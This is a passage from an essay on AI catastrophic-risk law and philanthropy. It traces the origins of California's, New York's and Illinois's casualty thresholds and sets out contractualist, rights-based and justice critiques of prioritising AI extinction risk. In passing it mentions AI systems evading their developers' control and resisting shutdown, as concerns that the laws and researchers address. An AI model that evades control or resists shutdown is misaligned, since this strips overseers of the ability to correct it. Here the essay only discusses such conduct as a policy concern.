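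American applicants may have protection under other laws. The duties in New York's act add to those in existing law, and according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. So the catastrophic-risk laws don't show that state lawmakers generally put catastrophe first. But discrimination law may give the 100,000 applicants little protection if the system's mistakes affect every group equally.

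### Who wrote the thresholds

The best evidence that effective altruism influenced these laws comes from California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) describes the bill as mainly about preventing mass casualties or very large financial losses. Wang contrasts it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included protection from discrimination in its idea of safety, so a model could meet either standard while failing the other.

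The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with Open Philanthropy funding, was one of the sponsors of SB 1047. Its leader, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the 2022 research agenda on existential risk. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill and often help to write it. The blog From the New World, which opposed SB 1047, quotes a Pirate Wires article that says the centre and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name". That is an opponent's description, but the sponsorship alone shows that people who put extinction first had a direct part in the bill. The blog also criticizes supporters for switching from talking about extinction to talking about bioterrorism. They may have been hiding their real reasons or looking for arguments that more lawmakers already accepted.

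Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn that advice into law. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a wider set of supporters for SB 53, including groups worried about AI going rogue, a state oversight commission and a large trade union, which could want whistleblower protection without having any view about the far future.

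The legislature's stated reasons include hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction or future generations. They also don't explain the threshold of 50 people. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used 100 or more. Halving the number makes little difference to someone worried about the deaths of 8 billion people, so the thresholds look more like the result of ordinary bargaining than of moral calculation.

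Effective altruism probably had more influence through the companies. OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic adopted one in 2023. GovAI says such company frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies were already doing. The legislature gave a similar reason for the bill, adding that not all developers reported consistently. People who feared extinction helped develop the practice, but a company that already followed it also had a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow it.

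New York and Illinois add little independent evidence, because lawmakers there largely reused California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature addressed her concerns by aligning the bill with California's law. New York therefore probably used the same threshold mainly for consistency. In Illinois, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks. The Daily Herald reports that she also spoke of not waiting for Congress.

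The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had categories for banned and high-risk uses but no systemic-risk tier. Negotiators added that tier after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a political issue. The timing suggests that progress in AI influenced the decision more than any change in European lawmakers' ethics.

### Older laws that count victims

Lawmakers used casualty thresholds long before anyone coined the term "effective altruism" in 2011. US nuclear regulations dating from the 1960s define an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" partly by its effects outside the plant. An accident meets that part of the test if it kills or hospitalizes five people or causes $5 million of damage. A 2002 federal law lets federal courts hear lawsuits arising from "a single accident", such as a plane crash, if it kills at least 75 people in one place. Both rules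 closely resemble SB 53, although its drafters may not have copied them.

A numerical threshold is also easier to enforce than a phrase like "fundamental destabilization". Officials can count 51 victims after a disaster, whereas to decide whether an employer wrongly rejected someone, they have to work out what a fair decision would have been. But SB 53 requires companies to assess disasters that have not happened, whose victims nobody can count. Ease of counting also does not explain why the threshold is 50 rather than one. Aviation authorities, for example, treat a flight as an accident if its operation kills or seriously injures even one person on board. California's legislature said it wanted to track the most serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, which helps explain why it set high thresholds for both harm and revenue.

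All three states included a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which older disaster laws do not explain. That clause reflects the fear of misalignment that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the researchers around them had been developing for about twenty years. Their influence explains this part of the definition best, though a lawmaker who expects such a failure to kill 51 people next year also has enough reason to support it.

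## What moral theories that refuse to add people up say about AI risk

A law that applies only above 50 casualties makes sense only if 50 deaths are worse than one. Almost everyone accepts this, though a few philosophers don't, and many more deny that a large number of small harms can outweigh a serious one. The case for putting extinction first multiplies a small change in probability by billions of people, so it is much weaker if these philosophers are right.

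### One life against five

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined owning a supply of a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them, David, needs all of it to survive, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five unless there is some special reason to favour David.

Taurek asked how anyone could justify to David that he should give up his own drug, which he needs to survive, to save five strangers. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David might ask, "Worse for whom?" His death is worse for him, and each stranger's death is worse for that stranger, but no one person suffers all five deaths. Taurek held the same view of pain. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

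When there is no special reason to care more about either side, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of being saved. John T. Sanders describes a case with one person on one side and ten billion on the other, where the view still implies a coin toss, a conclusion few people can accept.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, looked for the mistake in a simpler case, where a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek argued that the bystander has no duty to save the life, because the second stranger could permissibly save his own arm and the bystander's duties must be the same as his. Parfit asked whether some difference between the bystander and the second stranger could explain why only the bystander has that duty. One obvious possible explanation is that people may give extra weight to their own bodies, while a bystander has no reason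 to give the arm extra weight.

Taurek's view gives a philanthropist very little guidance about AI. He thought David would wrong nobody by keeping his own drug instead of using it to save five other people, because the five have no claim on it. For the same reason, he thought another owner could give the drug to David. Similarly, if neither malaria patients nor future generations have a claim on a donor's money, the donor may fund whichever they care about more.

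### Comparing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is much more widely held. Scanlon thinks an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. As Emma Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, so a fall in the world's total well-being is not a valid complaint. They also can't pool their complaints, which must be compared one against one.

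In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes while millions of people are watching. If the viewers' annoyance adds up, a large enough audience would justify making Jones wait. Scanlon thinks the rescuers must free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

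Contractualists can still justify saving five people over one. Each of the five has a complaint as strong as the single person's, so one of their complaints balances his. The other four could reasonably object to a principle under which their presence made no difference. Contractualists therefore often agree with consequentialists when the competing harms are equally severe, and disagree when many small harms compete with a few large ones.

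Scanlon is no longer sure of the theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says that his two main contributions to the idea of justifying our actions to others "may well have been mistakes". One of those contributions was to build a specific moral theory on the idea.

Many philosophers prefer a compromise called limited aggregation, under which claims add up only when each is close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. This allows a rescuer to save ten people from losing the use of their arms and legs instead of saving one from death, but never to let someone die to prevent any number of headaches. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, takes a test for "close enough" from Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm to spare a stranger the larger one. You may refuse to save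 a stranger's life if doing so would paralyse you, but not if it would only give you a headache.

Van Gils warns that if views of this kind keep Scanlon's verdict about Jones, they work only when no more than two groups compete. A donor choosing between malaria, pandemics and AI has to compare at least three groups.

### Before or after the harm

Anyone who compares complaints needs a way to measure them when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists use each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while *ex post* contractualists use the harms people end up suffering, whoever they are.

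Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, gives a simplified version of his main example. A million children will die unless a government gives them one of two vaccines. The first fails at random in 1 per cent of cases, so 10,000 children will die, and nobody can tell which. The second saves every child except 10,000 who carry a particular gene, whom it will kill, and doctors already know who they are.

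Either way, 10,000 children die, so an ex post contractualist has no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other. Most people would choose the vaccine that fails at random. Ex ante, it exposes every child to a 1 per cent risk, while with the other, particular children are certain to die.

The ex post approach can also force something on people that none of them wants. Curran describes a disease that will kill exactly one person in a group of a million. A pill would prevent this death but make everyone nauseous, and each person would rather run the tiny risk than take the pill. Since one death is far worse than any one person's nausea, an ex post contractualist would give them all the pill.

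### Grants A and B without a total

Whether we add people up affects which of the two invented grants from the beginning we should pick. Grant A is worth 18 days to each person it helps, and Grant B's one-in-a-million cut in AI risk is worth 21 minutes to someone with 40 years left, so an ex ante contractualist picks A. Including 10¹⁶ future people wouldn't strengthen the case for B, because it would only add more weak claims.

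Grant B can still win if it does more for each person. It overtakes A when

cut in each person's risk × 40 years > 0.05 years

which means a cut of more than 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points. That is 1,250 times the cut in the original example, but it may be achievable if the danger is large. If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, and the risk is one in ten, as Ord estimated, it gives each living person about 15 days, provided the catastrophe would come soon, and $1.25 billion gives them 18. Coefficient Giving's expected budget for technical AI safety and related work in 2026 would therefore come close to the threshold.

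At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a 0.1 per cent risk, Grant B can never match Grant A, because removing the risk completely would give each person only 15 expected days. A treaty that halved a one-in-ten risk would give each person two expected years, or 40 times what Grant A offers. Someone who never adds one person's benefit to another's can therefore rank a large, near AI risk very high, but they need a much more alarming forecast than someone who does. The forecasts of people like Karnofsky therefore matter more in explaining their priorities, since someone who expected catastrophe within 20 years could prioritize AI risk without counting future generations or adding up benefits to present ones.

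Limited aggregation lowers the threshold. If claims count once they are a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, Grant B needs to give each person 1.8 days, which takes a cut of 0.0125 percentage points. Just below that point, none of its 8 billion claims count, but at that point they all do, and they are worth 40 million years in total against Grant A's 500,000. Consequentialists find it hard to believe that such a small improvement in a grant could change its standing so much.

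Judging ex post gives different answers depending on whether people share the risk. If each person faced a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die without Grant B. Each of them would lose 40 years, which is far worse than losing 18 days, so Grant B would be the better choice even without adding up losses across people. But people share the risk of the AI catastrophe that Grant B addresses, which would kill everyone or no one.

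| How the donor measures complaints | Strongest claim on A | Strongest claim on B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 18 days | 21 minutes | A |
| Ex post, if each person's risk were separate | 18 days | 40 years | B |
| Ex post, shared risk, discounted by probability | 18 days | 21 minutes | A |
| Ex post, shared risk, not discounted | 18 days | 40 years | B |

The approach in the last row could be used to defend work on extinction, but it would also rule out almost all ordinary activity. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a minute chance of being hit by a falling plane. If his possible death counted in full, airlines could never use the route. Curran concludes that ex post contractualists must discount unlikely harms before comparing them.

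That gives them a reason other than the size of the total to distinguish between AI risks. Faulty diagnostic software used in thousands of hospitals will almost certainly kill somebody, so the victims' complaints keep nearly all their strength. If a single shared catastrophe has the same expected number of deaths but is unlikely to happen, the complaints against it are heavily discounted.

### Ten patients or safer AI

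Curran applies all four combinations of these views to a choice about AI. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Its people face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

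Arthur should treat the patients on all four views. Ex ante, each patient faces near-certain death, while each citizen could gain only a one-in-two-million better chance of survival. Limited aggregation does not justify the research either, because the citizens' claims are too weak to count. Curran illustrates this with a man who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. The man must cross to help, even at a very small risk to his own life, so a very small risk of death does not count against a likely death.

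There is no possible outcome in which 50 people die, so judging ex post doesn't favour the research on the grounds that 50 deaths are worse than ten. Arthur can't tell the patients that he is letting them die to save 50 others, because he is almost certain that his money will save nobody. Curran thinks this matters morally, even though the expected values are the same as they would be if each citizen's risk were separate.

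One objection is that many people think the risk from AI is much higher than one in a million. Curran replies that the strength of a claim depends on how far an intervention lowers the risk, not on how large the risk was originally. She argues that actions now can make only a tiny difference to the very far future, because nobody can control it reliably. This reply is much stronger against work for people in 100,000 years than against work on a catastrophe that may happen in ten years. If a treaty could cut everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, the 8 billion claims would probably pass the test, because most people think you may refuse a 5 per cent chance of death even to save a stranger. Limited aggregation would then allow those claims to be added together, and they would easily outweigh the claims of the ten patients.

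A contractualist who refuses to add up people's claims at all would still treat the patients. The same reasoning counts against bednets. If protecting one child costs $8, and nets save a life for every $4,000 spent, each child's risk of death falls by 0.2 percentage points. A patient who will certainly die without treatment has a claim about 500 times stronger. Curran accepts that many existing public health policies have this structure. A donor who drops AI safety for contractualist reasons therefore can't simply move the money to GiveWell's favourite charities.

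Heikkinen compares a $1 million donation to GiveDirectly, whose cash transfers would significantly benefit about a thousand very poor households, with the same donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The most plausible views that restrict aggregation favour GiveDirectly, because each household is sure to gain, while research on AI offers each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting.

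Curran also considers how contractualists could help later generations. They would look for benefits they could be confident of delivering, such as money left in trust. Funding research or literacy to speed up progress may be another, but a world five years more advanced might improve each life only slightly. A contractualist may reject speeding up progress because no individual gains enough from it, whereas Bostrom rejected it because extinction wastes so much more potential well-being.

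### What would be wrong with extinction?

Contractualists do not have to treat the end of humanity as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only those give someone a personal complaint.

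For contractualists, an AI that killed 8 billion people would be a terrible wrong, but for the same reasons as any other mass killing. If people with AI companions freely stopped having children and humanity died out over several centuries, nobody would have been killed, and contractualists might find nothing to object to unless the last generations suffered. Bostrom would count both cases as existential catastrophes. Contractualists would also see little of the enormous difference Parfit saw between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone, because the second war adds only 1 per cent more victims.

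Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people. But even if people who never exist can have complaints, their number is not enough to make preventing extinction the first priority. Heikkinen argues that being brought into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. If so, humanity's survival gives a very large number of people a moderate benefit each, and someone who refuses to add those benefits up will help the poor first. Curran simply assumes that future people have the same sort of claims as anyone else, and she still finds those claims too weak.

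Heikkinen suggests that longtermists who want to accommodate these views might give more attention to futures in which people suffer intensely. If an AI tortured its prisoners, each of them would have a stronger complaint than anyone could have about never being born. But if the chance of preventing the torture is tiny, or if nobody can say which people would suffer, ex ante contractualists may discount those complaints too.

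Another reason to prevent extinction does not depend on anybody's complaint. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two answers to why humanity should survive: that we should maximize the number of happy lives, and that humanity is valuable for its own sake and sustaining it is the right response to that value. People who try to save a species or a great cathedral often think in the second way, without estimating how many people will benefit.

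Someone who holds the second view can regard extinction as uniquely bad even if they expect only a few billion more people. But they can't use the view to decide how many malaria deaths to accept for a slightly better chance of survival. The view also applies less well to some dangers that longtermists fear, such as permanent oppression, which humanity could survive. Owen Clifton, whose work Queen's University summarizes, raises a related difficulty for utilitarians. Losing a utopian future seems terrible, unlike losing a dystopian one, yet a large enough dystopia could contain more happiness in total.

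### May a company endanger everyone without asking?

So far the question has been whom a donor should help. A company that builds a dangerous AI system exposes people to a risk, and many people think this needs a stronger justification than failing to help them does. Taurek thought that David was allowed to keep his drug while five strangers died, but that the strangers would be murderers if they took it from him.

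Comparing the size of complaints can miss this difference. Suppose a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of giving everyone five more years of life. A woman with five years left can expect to gain four years from it, while a boy with 70 years left can expect to lose two and a half. Her complaint if the company stops is therefore larger than his if it goes ahead. An ex ante contractualist who considered only the size of complaints would let the company go ahead, despite the 10 per cent chance of extinction.

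Someone who believes in rights can reject that comparison. The boy has a right that others not put his life in serious danger without his agreement, but the woman has no right that the company extend hers, so her larger gain does not entitle the company to gamble with his life. A consequentialist who found that the gains outweighed the losses across the world's population would still have to explain why the boy must bear a risk he never accepted.

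On this view, the wrong is the developer's own act of endangering people. Suppose a company's system adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but its safety research removes three points from the risk created by its rivals. The total risk falls by one point, so a donor who ranks projects by expected value has reason to support the company. Someone who starts from rights will object that the company should stop or get permission, because good research cannot justify endangering people, just as a surgeon who has saved three patients may not kill two.

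Getting permission from 8 billion people is impossible if each has a veto, since somebody will always refuse. Parliaments can decide on behalf of their citizens, as they do with nuclear power stations, but no parliament represents everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. Young children can't consent. The state laws on catastrophic risk require developers to publish their plans and report incidents, which informs the public without asking for its agreement. A licensing system or an international treaty would come closer to obtaining that agreement.

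Donors who accept this argument have reason to support campaigns for a halt, licences or treaties, even if alignment research would remove more risk per dollar. The four large grants that Coefficient Giving publicized in 2026 went mostly to research on misalignment, which fits better with the aim of reducing total risk. This is weak evidence about the funder's ethics, because a donor who believed in a right not to be endangered might also think a halt is politically impossible and fund research as the next best option.

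Believers in rights also have to explain which risks need consent. Drivers, airlines and power stations all impose small risks of death on people who never agreed to them. One common answer is that a risk is acceptable if it is small, is part of a practice that benefits everyone exposed to it, and comes with compensation for victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of a justified risk deserve a reasonable amount of compensation. Extinction presents a more basic problem, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

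Companies can answer, as Anthropic did when it dropped its original promise to pause, that stopping would let less careful rivals take the lead. Greaves and MacAskill's wider case relies on the similar idea that moral restrictions lose their force when enough is at stake, which Heikkinen calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, you may lie to a murderer to save ten lives.

Heikkinen replies that the example persuades us because each of the ten has a far stronger claim than the murderer's claim not to be lied to, and that the example gives us no reason to let one person die to prevent any number of broken fingernails. This is a good reply to longtermists who add up minor benefits, but it doesn't settle the argument about a pause, where lives are at stake on both sides. If a rival would build something deadlier, a company that stopped might leave everyone in greater danger. Some believers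 in rights would still want it to stop, while others would want strong evidence about the rival from someone with no financial stake.

### Do these views handle risk badly?

The most serious consequentialist reply is that a theory which rules out work on AI catastrophe also seems to rule out sensible precautions against ordinary disasters. Curran imagines a volcano above a city of 10 million people. It has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all, and an engineering project would remove the danger. For the same money, doctors could save a man called Donald from a fatal illness. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the reasoning about Arthur implies that the government should treat Donald instead. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

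Her first defence is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects enough towns from enough disasters can be almost sure of saving somebody, and that person's complaint is as strong as Donald's. But this defence would reject a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, which looks well worth having, because a 70 per cent chance of avoiding death is still a weaker claim than Donald's. It could also approve a useless project that joined a programme already likely to succeed. Limited aggregation would fix the 70 per cent case, since claims that strong are close enough to Donald's to be added together.

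Work on extinction is difficult to pool in this way because humanity can die out only once, whereas floods strike many towns. Curran thinks a programme would need an impractical number of long-term projects to be nearly certain to save a life.

She also points out that engineers know how to save people from many natural disasters. An evacuation plan will work if the volcano erupts, and the longer people live beneath it, the more likely they are to need the plan. By contrast, waiting longer does not make anyone more confident that a project to improve the far future will succeed. Some AI safety work may be more like the evacuation plan than she allows. If engineers developed a shutdown method they knew would stop a hostile system, its value would depend mainly on how likely people were to need it. Research that may never produce a working method is harder to defend.

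Greaves and MacAskill raise a different objection, that at least some of the people who have voted or who fought in the Second World War had a duty to do so, even though each made only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can matter when nothing more serious competes with them. On his view, people should vote, but not if it means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. He also notes that consequentialists have trouble explaining why a single vote matters when it almost never changes the result.

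Ex ante contractualists also face a problem when many people are at risk. If a certain death always outweighs a small risk, a government would have to save one known patient even if any number of unidentified people died as a result. Frick avoids this by treating the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, so a large enough total benefit can still matter. Heikkinen's comparison of GiveDirectly with AI research therefore assumes that the research has a higher expected value, but not an overwhelmingly higher one.

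Longtermists dispute that assumption. Someone who shared Frick's view but believed that AI safety saves at least 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, might still fund AI safety. If only 30 billion more people will ever live, most of that advantage disappears, and the claims of people who need help now would probably take priority.

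## The critique from justice, power and present harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its harshest critics were researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that these researchers thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harm the industry was already doing.

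The letter's critics are more concerned with who suffers harms, who ranks them and which institutions produce them than with the contractualists' question of whether small harms add up. They argue that work on catastrophe takes resources from people whom AI already hurts, that a rich and unrepresentative group chose to prioritize catastrophe, that this priority descends from eugenics, and that adding up welfare hides injustice. Several of these arguments often appear in the same article, but a reader can accept one and reject the others.

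### Does catastrophe take resources from present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned (TIME, *Timnit Gebru*). In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving the field's research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

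That accusation goes further than the charge of distraction, because it implies that safety money made things worse. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and FTX's investment in Anthropic lend it some support. Some people who fear extinction make the same complaint about the OpenAI grant.

The milder claim, that catastrophe distracts from present harms, was common enough by 2023 for the journal *Nature* to run an editorial, listed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Whether the claim is true depends on what the money would otherwise have done. If d is the share that would have gone to present AI harms, then

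loss to work on present harms = d × new money for catastrophic risk

If a foundation has a fixed AI budget, each dollar it spends on AI safety is a dollar less for work on present harms, so d is 1. For Coefficient Giving, d is probably close to zero, because it compares AI with causes such as malaria, pandemics and farm animals. Without its AI programme, the money would more likely have gone to bednets than to audits of hiring software. But even a small d can matter to a small field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion to technical AI safety and related work this year. If d were 0.02, work on present harms would lose $20 million, a fifth of what the ten foundations in Humanity AI plan to spend in an average year.

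Political attention and company staff are harder to expand than philanthropy. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from existing products. That pattern fits the distraction claim, but companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money on moderation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines can't show which explanation is right, because their participants had no staff or budget to allocate.

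Defenders reply that funders chose catastrophic risk because hardly anyone else was working on it. This was true in 2015, but work on algorithmic harm was short of money too. Bristow and colleagues report that people who spent their careers on it struggled to get funding, and that some suffered professionally for raising the issue. If both fields were neglected, a funder who picked one must have done so because of the size of the stakes or its own forecasts. The reply is also weaker now that alignment research receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

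Another reply is that a catastrophe would harm the poor most. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic who says that elites are unlikely to be harmed by AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". The critic meant this as a reason to distrust elite priorities, but it also implies that poor people would suffer first in a disaster. A pathogen designed with AI would probably kill a larger share of people in places with few hospitals. A donor who cares most about the worst off therefore has good reason to help prevent it.

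However, this reply works only for disasters that leave survivors. Extinction kills everyone, so nobody suffers more from it than anyone else, and longtermists usually rank survivable disasters far below it. A donor persuaded by the reply might therefore fund vaccines, food reserves and hospitals in poor countries before funding research on misalignment.

### Who chose the priority?

The best-known complaint about legitimacy comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers inside the field of existential risk, in a paper they released in 2021 and later revised. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the field's dominant outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the total view, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the belief that using technology to turn humans into something beyond human has value).

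Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition of existential risk has values built into it. Because Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation, a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that strange. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from what would be bad about it, so that people with different values can use the results.

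As evidence that the outlook is unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism. The share among LessWrong members is almost three times as high. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male, but one association's members are poor evidence about AI safety researchers today.

An unusual moral theory can still lead to a popular conclusion. Most US voters polled in 2023 wanted extinction risk from AI to be a global priority, but when Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans, respondents ranked extinction below most everyday issues. A representative group of citizens might well have included extinction in an AI research programme, but they seem less likely to have put it first.

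The forecasts also depended on a few people's judgement. In Salon's *Selling “longtermism”*, the philosopher Émile Torres contrasts Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century with the futurist Bruce Tonn's estimate that the chance of human extinction is one in tens of millions or less. Torres suspects that Ord chose a number alarming enough to attract money without making the problem look hopeless. Torres offers no direct evidence of that motive, and the two estimates cover different outcomes. But Ord and Tonn differ so widely that it matters a great deal which of them a donor trusts.

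Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. The trustees of the Ford and MacArthur foundations also fit that definition, as do many professors who advise governments on algorithmic bias, so the complaint applies to philanthropy generally. The philosopher Alice Crary makes this broader complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), arguing that tax exemptions let rich donors direct money that voters could otherwise have controlled.

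Donors can answer that the money is theirs. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) lists "The EA community does not own its donors' money", a rejoinder to some of Cremer's proposed reforms. That is legally correct, but it doesn't explain why donors' judgement should decide which dangers a whole field studies.

A better defence is that groups with different values can each address the problems they care about most. Longtermists can lead research on extinction while others lead work on poverty or civil rights, and each may achieve more than if they all had to agree on everything. This arrangement becomes harder to defend once a group advises governments, whose policies bind everyone. Cremer and Kemp note that UK prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work and that a report by the UN secretary-general discussed existential risk.

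Longtermists can also point out that a poll of living people leaves out future generations, who make up most of those with something at stake. But future people did not appoint Bostrom or Karnofsky to speak for them, and nobody knows whether they would prefer a galaxy full of digital minds or a quiet planet.

A priority may also survive longer if people are afraid to question it. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments about whether to publish and whether funders might then refuse to support them. This is one side's account, and it says they feared losing grants, not that they lost any. Coefficient Giving does fund Transformer, which has published criticism of the safety community's insularity.

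### Whose word is "safety"?

Lazar and Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot answer the critical questions about safety, and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's dangers. Researchers who take this approach study an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. A technical researcher might ask whether a fraud detector's scores are accurate, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether overworked officials ever overrule it and whether a wrongly accused person can afford to appeal.

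Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names. He suspected that people who study bias were broadening the term to undermine work on preventing extinction. Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had used the broad meaning first, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it.

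Yudkowsky is right that the two projects need different skills, since a test for biased lending would be little help in finding out whether a model resists shutdown. But giving them separate names would not settle how much money each project gets or whose experts a minister should consult. Some alignment researchers share the worry about representation. The LessWrong post *Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI* warns of powerful systems aligned to an "unexamined, unrepresentative 'we'".

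### Does the priority descend from eugenics?

Gebru and Torres make a historical argument in a 2024 First Monday article. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope posthuman minds will spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning well. Torres explains in the Truthdig article *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed an acronym because people like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them each time became unmanageable.

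*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, to British and American eugenics. It argues that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition persist in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

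An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed the correlation coefficient that researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. Gebru and Torres also make a narrower claim than some readers assume. According to a summary by Globaia, their subject is the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, it better explains why people wanted to build AGI than why others ranked its danger above that of biased software.

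People inside the supposed bundle also disagree about whether to slow AI down. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people whom AI could save will die if it is delayed. Both believe that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections but vote for different candidates. Their shared beliefs may explain why both men think AI matters so much, but they don't settle whether a donor should fund efforts to slow it down or speed it up.

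Brennan adds that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, since two donors with the same forecast can fund different causes if only one counts future lives.

The critics' strongest example, which doesn't depend on any theory about ancestry, is a 2013 doctoral thesis that Crary cites. In it, Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

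Anyone who adds up effects over the far future and accepts his economic premise can reach the original conclusion without holding any eugenic belief. Adding up effects this way means valuing people partly by their usefulness to later generations, which many find repugnant. But GiveWell and Open Philanthropy kept funding bednets in poor countries, so the argument did not determine their health budgets.

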